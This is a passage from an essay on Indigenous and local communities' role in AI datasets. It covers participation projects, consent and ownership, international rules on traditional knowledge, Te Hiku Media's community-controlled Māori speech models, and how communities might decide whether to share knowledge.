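| Indonesian oil palm | Researchers | Interpreters and students | Not reported | None reported |
| IKTRACE | Researchers set the aim; Inuit partners helped choose the categories | Software, then three academics | Not reported | Chatbot planned |

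CyberTracker comes closest to answering the criticism, since trackers helped set its aim, earned wages and published research. World Wide Dishes put people from the countries concerned in charge of the design but didn't pay the contributors. The oil-palm project had money and trained students, but farmers had little say. In several of these projects local people influenced the categories, which is an improvement on labelling to someone else's list, though none of the projects shows them building a better model.

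Chan and colleagues, who acknowledge that they all worked at North American institutions, want labellers to get training for jobs in model development and local people to become managers. They quote Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, which rejects "shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators or consumers". World Wide Dishes recruited partly through Masakhane, so some of its volunteers may have had the skills to do more than fill in a form.

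*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 projects in which the people affected by an AI system could influence it. About half (65) are in North America and Europe, while 16 are in Africa, 11 in Asia and 7 in Latin America. Most of the rest span several regions.

Mushkani warns against reading this as a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and only projects with public documents qualified. A European city that publishes a register of its algorithms is therefore easier to find than a farmers' group that organises by voice message in Quechua, so the true northern share may be lower. On the other hand, the country figures include 48 projects in the United States and Canada, ten more than the regional figure for all of North America, perhaps because the regional count puts some of them under "global".

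Mushkani's map leaves out projects in which people merely supplied data, so it can't show how common those are. Its counts therefore don't necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues, even though people had a say in defining the problem in 85 projects and in collecting data in only 37. The map does support the complaint about design, since people took part in training a model in only 16 projects and in developing one in 9.

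### Missing failures and missing comparisons

The people who ran these projects wrote the main accounts of them, and people seldom write up projects that fail. For example, if 30 out of 100 projects succeed, and the organisers publish 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, readers see 24 successes and 7 failures and conclude that such projects succeed 77 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent.

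In 2020 Sloane and colleagues proposed a searchable database of failed designs, especially those in which participation had gone wrong. Mushkani's map can't be used this way because it has no label for failure. It marks 79 of its 131 projects as active and 19 as completed, and gives an end date for only 29. Some of the "active" projects may have stopped without anyone updating a website. Liebenberg and colleagues' account of the Kalahari pilot is useful partly because they admit that the money ran out.

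Few projects have a comparison group either. Liebenberg and colleagues cite a study across several countries in which community members and scientists reached similar conclusions about the state of species and natural resources. That is good evidence that local people can collect sound data, but it doesn't show that a model trained on their data would do better. To test this, researchers could spend equal amounts on labels from farmers and from distant workers, train the same model on each set, and test both versions on farms that neither group had labelled. They would have to visit those farms to get the correct labels.

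The Indonesian dataset would be an inexpensive place to start. Farmers in Riau could check a few hundred of the patches that interpreters marked as other cropland, and the researchers could retrain a model with and without their corrections. The result would be worth publishing even if the corrections made no difference. This test still wouldn't show whether a project like CyberTracker succeeded, because Brahman had asked for work for trackers, and that success is measured by how many trackers have jobs.

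## Consent, ownership and the choice to withhold knowledge

The growers in Bali sent videos in return for payment, and the volunteers who described their food for World Wide Dishes were given a consent form. But agreeing to one project doesn't settle what others may do with the data years later. Some communities have responded by setting their own terms, and others have refused to share.

### How inclusion can do harm

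Some knowledge is meant only for certain people. In 1976, Pitjantjatjara men went to court in Australia's Northern Territory over *Nomads of the Australian Desert*, a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford that revealed ceremonial secrets elders had shared with him in confidence some 35 years earlier. The court stopped the book's sale in the Territory. That remedy worked because the book had only just come out. It would be of little use once a text had spread across the web, where a program that collects pages for training cannot identify which ceremonies are secret.

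A record can also lead collectors to a rare plant. In *Do Not Publish* (2017), the ecologists David Lindenmayer and Ben Scheele warned that poachers use published locations to find rare species. The team in Bali left maps out of its software because it feared such misuse. iNaturalist hides the exact position of many threatened species and instead shows a random point in a box 0.2 degrees wide, or about 22 kilometres at the equator. This gives less protection if the photograph shows a recognisable temple, and image models are getting better at estimating where a picture was taken.

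Companies may also profit from knowledge without giving anything back. In the 1990s, South Africa's national research council patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a succulent that San hunters had long chewed to stave off hunger, without consulting the San. After protests, the council agreed in 2003 to pay them 6 per cent of its royalties, but companies later gave up on the drug and the San received little. A patent identifies an invention and an owner, but when a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot trained on millions of documents, nobody can easily work out how much one remedy contributed to the company's income.

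The last harm makes the others harder to repair. Training adjusts billions of numbers for each batch of examples, so the model has no single entry for a remedy that a developer could delete. The developer can retrain the model without the remedy, which is expensive, or block answers that mention it. Cheaper "unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but the knowledge often comes back after a little further training. If the developer has published the model, other people have copies that the developer can't recall. Azin and colleagues mention that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it improperly. Deleting data from a repository prevents new downloads but doesn't change models already trained on it.

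### What the international rules cover

The broadest rule is Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It says that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their traditional knowledge, including seeds, medicines and knowledge of the properties of plants and animals. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, stresses that these rights belong to groups. Most privacy laws protect individuals, so a dataset without names can comply with them and still expose what a whole village knows.

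However, the Declaration is not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company under it directly. Governments have to put it into national law, and Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and doesn't recognise collective privacy. The Declaration also doesn't cover farming villages whose people aren't Indigenous. A 2018 UN declaration on the rights of peasants covers their traditional knowledge of crop seeds, but it isn't binding either.

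The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, binds the countries that have joined it. Where national law requires it, anyone who wants to study a plant's genes or biochemistry must get permission and agree on how to share the benefits. Similar rules apply to what Indigenous and local communities know about the plant. But the United States isn't a party, and the EU's version covers this knowledge only if it is described in the contract between the two sides. Photographing a sugar palm and labelling its uses isn't research on its genes or biochemistry, so the Protocol probably doesn't apply to a dataset like Bali-26. The newer Cali Fund invites voluntary contributions from companies that profit from digital genetic sequences, with at least half of the money meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. It doesn't cover data about how people use plants.

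Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, adopted the newest treaty in May 2024 after more than two decades of talks. It deals only with patents. According to IISD, a research institute, an applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource must disclose the country of origin or the source. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with that resource, the applicant must name the people or community who provided it. The treaty doesn't require the applicant to get their consent or pay them. An applicant who doesn't know the source can say so, and a country can cancel a patent for failure to disclose only if there was fraud.

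The treaty isn't yet in force. According to WIPO, it will take effect three months after 15 eligible parties have formally joined. The legal scholar Chidi Oguamanam, writing for Open AIR (2026), counted four in July 2026: Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru. WIPO dates Peru's ratification to 8 July, so the first four took about 25 months. At that rate the fifteenth would join in 2032, though it could happen sooner. AllAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that Liberia's legislature approved the treaty in November, but a country counts only once it has deposited its papers with WIPO. Indonesia has signed but hadn't ratified by July. The United States staunchly opposes the treaty. Oguamanam reports frustration, mainly among developing countries, that separate talks on protecting traditional knowledge itself have lost momentum.

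### Do the rules cover AI training?

None of the three texts mentions AI training, and they differ in which uses of knowledge they would affect.

| What a company does | UN Declaration | Nagoya Protocol | WIPO treaty, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews healers and develops a drug from their plants | Right applies, but needs national law | Consent and shared benefits, where national law requires them | Source disclosed in any patent application |
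| Trains a chatbot on published plant uses | Right arguably applies, but needs national law | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Publishes the location of a sacred plant | Right arguably applies, but needs national law | Not covered | Not covered |

AI may also weaken the disclosure rule. At a September 2026 event reported by WHO (2026), the law professor Margo Bagley said that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on traditional medicine but make it harder to trace what the knowledge holders contributed. Suppose a company asks a model for plants that might reduce inflammation. The model suggests one because its training data included a report of interviews with healers, but its answer doesn't cite the report. The company can then truthfully write on its patent application that it knows of no community that provided the knowledge.

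Copyright does little to fill this gap. It protects the wording of a book or the recording of a song, but not the fact that a root treats fever. In the EU, copyright owners can opt out of commercial data mining of their work. But the copyright in a book about a village's plants usually belongs to the ethnobotanist or the publisher, so the villagers may have no say in whether to opt out.

### Principles, labels and licences

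Because the law covers so little, Indigenous organisations have developed their own tools. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement the older FAIR principles, which are meant to make data easy to find and reuse. The CARE principles set out what researchers should consider, but there is no penalty for ignoring them, so a project can endorse them without giving a community any real power.

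Traditional Knowledge labels are digital tags that a community attaches to material a museum or library already holds, to explain where it came from and how people should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. A related set of ten Biocultural labels, such as "Open to commercialization", is for research data on living things. Three Māori tribes have applied these labels to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes.

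The Traditional Knowledge labels have no legal force, as Kukutai acknowledges, but they help curators and researchers who want to act properly. They are less useful against automatic collection, because a program that saves only a picture and its caption loses the label. Native Nations Institute's *The World’s First Indigenous Data Standard* introduces an industry standard that may help, IEEE 2890-2025, which sets out how to describe and record where Indigenous peoples' data come from. If dataset-makers followed it, this information could stay with the data in later copies.

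Licences and contracts are stronger because a court can enforce them. In New Zealand, Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* keeps maps and cultural knowledge as the exclusive property of the Māori community and bars others from retaining or reusing them. But contracts usually bind only the people who sign them. If a consultant signs and then leaks a map of medicinal plants, the community can sue the consultant but may have no claim against a stranger who trains a model on it.

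### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, has put these ideas into practice, though with recordings of speech rather than records of plants. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five Māori tribes. According to its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), it interviewed elders about many subjects, mainly to pass on the way they spoke. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing them by hand was so slow that it decided to teach computers Māori.

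Te Hiku started by explaining the plan to elders and recording them reading phrases aloud. It also needed many more voices, including those of learners and children, so it ran a public campaign. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. That is about seven minutes per person. Few outside companies could have got so many people to contribute so quickly, and Te Hiku attributes its success partly to the trust it had built up over the years. According to ITU, Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers.

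Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It has published the app that collected the speech, but it doesn't release the data openly, and it decides on requests for the data according to Māori custom. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Outside developers who want to use its language tools must sign an agreement not to use them for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data, or for building their own collections of Māori text or speech. Te Hiku has also turned down companies that offered to buy recordings.

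With these data, Te Hiku built a transcription service, a synthetic voice and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, measure the transcription model by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

If a speaker says 200 words and the transcript has 12 wrong, 5 missing and 3 added, the word error rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Te Hiku also switched to a newer type of network, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra data alone. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. Te Hiku chose its own test recordings for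 the word error rate, and none of these figures comes from an independent comparison with other systems.

One episode shows the effect of local control. The model often dropped text when a second person started speaking, so the team trained a new version on clips of different speakers joined together. The error rate fell, but the language specialists noticed that the new model did worse on the northern dialect. People in the far north often pronounce the "wh" in *whakamua* ("forward") as "h". The old model had spelled such words correctly, but the new one wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

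The team refused to release the new version, although it had the better score. They suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as the letter "h". Adding about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. The team would have accepted another new mistake, a confusion between the words *ko* and *kua*, because the result was still grammatical. A company that looked only at the average score would probably have released the faulty version to the people who had supplied the voices.

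Te Hiku couldn't stop others from training on Māori speech. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech-recognition model. Thomson Reuters Foundation reports that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web, more than Te Hiku's own model was first trained on. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask who gave the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to build something from it and publish the result.

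Other communities may find it hard to copy Te Hiku, which had an archive going back to 1990, public grants and a staff of engineers. Kukutai also points to conditions specific to New Zealand, where Māori are about 17 per cent of the population, tribes have political and economic power, and the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their treasures. An Amazonian village with a few hundred speakers would have almost none of these advantages.

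### Proposals in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would give more communities this kind of control. The best known is the data commons, in which a community sets shared rules for who may use its data and how the benefits return to it. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, held a meeting on the idea in New York on 22 September 2026. In its conclusions, summarised in AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO calls for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design. *Whose Knowledge?* also points out that the meeting created no binding rules and that a technology company helped convene it.

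The practical result so far is a training programme for five or six teams, the *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*. According to its application form, teams get six months of mentoring, after which each should have a proposal to show to funders. Non-Indigenous applicants must prove that a community supports them, and Indigenous data experts choose the winners. The organisers also promise not to collect data about the communities. But every applicant needs a letter from an institution, which could exclude an informal group of elders or farmers, and the organisers don't promise money to run a commons afterwards.

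At the WHO event in Geneva the same day, James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International proposed federated governance for databases of traditional medicine. In a federated system, each community typically keeps its records on its own computers and answers approved queries, so there is no central copy to take. This protects the files, but anyone who trains a model on the answers can still keep what the model has learned.

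Others want firmer rights. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, presents an essay that calls for Indigenous peoples to have real authority over AI systems that use their data or knowledge. The Māori technologist Amber Craig made a similar case in November, arguing in an article by Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, that Māori data should stay under Māori control because its value otherwise goes to companies that don't care about the people it came from. Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, in *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, see data commons as a middle path, but warn that a single governance model for everyone would become another form of top-down pressure on communities.

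### The case for open data and the case for restriction

Supporters of open data can point out that people will ask chatbots about a region's plants whether or not anyone there has shared what they know, and that a model without the data may give unreliable answers. The GovLab's *Launch* (2025) warns of a "data winter" in which owners lock away data that could serve the public. The harm can be serious. NYU Steinhardt notes that emergency systems typically work only in official languages, which leaves out rural people who are often the most exposed to disasters.

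Publication can also protect knowledge from being taken. In 1995 two researchers in the United States obtained a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds. India's national research council had it cancelled by producing older texts that described the same use. Secrecy can also harm the community itself. Te Hiku warns that people sometimes guard knowledge so closely that their own relatives can't learn it. About 84 per cent of the five tribes' members live outside the far north, so Te Hiku puts recordings online for them.

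Those who favour restriction can reply that publication is irreversible, and that open data mostly benefits people who have the computers and engineers to use it. In its licence, Te Hiku makes the second argument about open-source technology, and it is a strong one given how little computing power the poorest countries have. Te Hiku's tools also show that a community can have good technology without giving its recordings away. But Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser with Mozilla's open software, so it gained a good deal from other people's openness.

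Whether a community should share knowledge depends largely on who would be harmed if a model lacked it. The community loses nothing if a chatbot can't explain a secret ceremony to a tourist, but its own members may get hurt if the chatbot can't recognise the local word for a flood or a poisonous root. This is a reason to share common names, warnings and ordinary farming advice fairly freely, and to withhold rituals, valuable remedies and the locations of rare plants.

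A community can also share knowledge without handing over a copy for training. It could run its own archive and let a company's chatbot look things up in it under a contract. The community could see what people asked, refuse some requests and cut off access if the company broke the contract, though the company might already have saved some answers. It could also keep a private set of questions, test models on its own computers and publish only the scores. Outsiders would learn how poorly a model answered questions about the community without seeing the answers. Such testing would work only with models that the community can download.

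### When a community disagrees

All of these tools require someone to decide on the community's behalf. In the late 1990s, a project led by the University of Georgia set out to study the medicinal plants of the Maya in Chiapas, Mexico, and to share any profits. Dozens of villages agreed, but an organisation of traditional healers and midwives objected that nobody had the authority to give away knowledge that many other Maya shared. The project ended in 2001. Both sides had a reasonable claim, since each village could speak for itself but not for everyone else who held the knowledge.

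Whether shared knowledge is published can depend almost entirely on the rule for consent. Suppose five villages know the same remedy, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to publish it, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance of publication is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If any one of them can agree for the rest, the chance is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 per cent. A collector who can go from village to village until one agrees is in effect using the second rule.

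The Biocultural labels include one for "Multiple communities", which records that several groups have rights but doesn't settle disputes between them. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, is trying to settle who should have guardianship of a synthetic Māori voice before releasing it. Keegan's team built the voice model from thousands of sentences read by one speaker, and Keegan is discussing its guardianship with the speaker's three tribes. A company has donated a year of hosting and computing power. After that, the guardians may have to find money to keep the model running.

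A licence also needs a person or body that can sign it and enforce it in court. Te Hiku can do this for its five tribes. The Dalem Tamblingan in Bali, who are still waiting for the government to recognise them as a community, might struggle to enforce a licence in their own name. Even a recognised council may not represent everyone. Most of its members may be men, even where women hold most of the knowledge about food plants, and young people who have moved to the city may want access that elders would refuse.

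A sensible rule would be to require wider agreement for uses that are harder to undo. A few families could decide on their own to keep a recording in a local archive, because they could withdraw it later. Releasing the same recording to train a public model should require the agreement of the other groups known to share the knowledge, since none of them could reverse the release. This rule would let a single group block a release that most people want. One partial solution is to publish only the parts that nobody disputes. A healer who objects could keep a private recipe out of the dataset while the neighbours shared the names of the plants that everybody grows.
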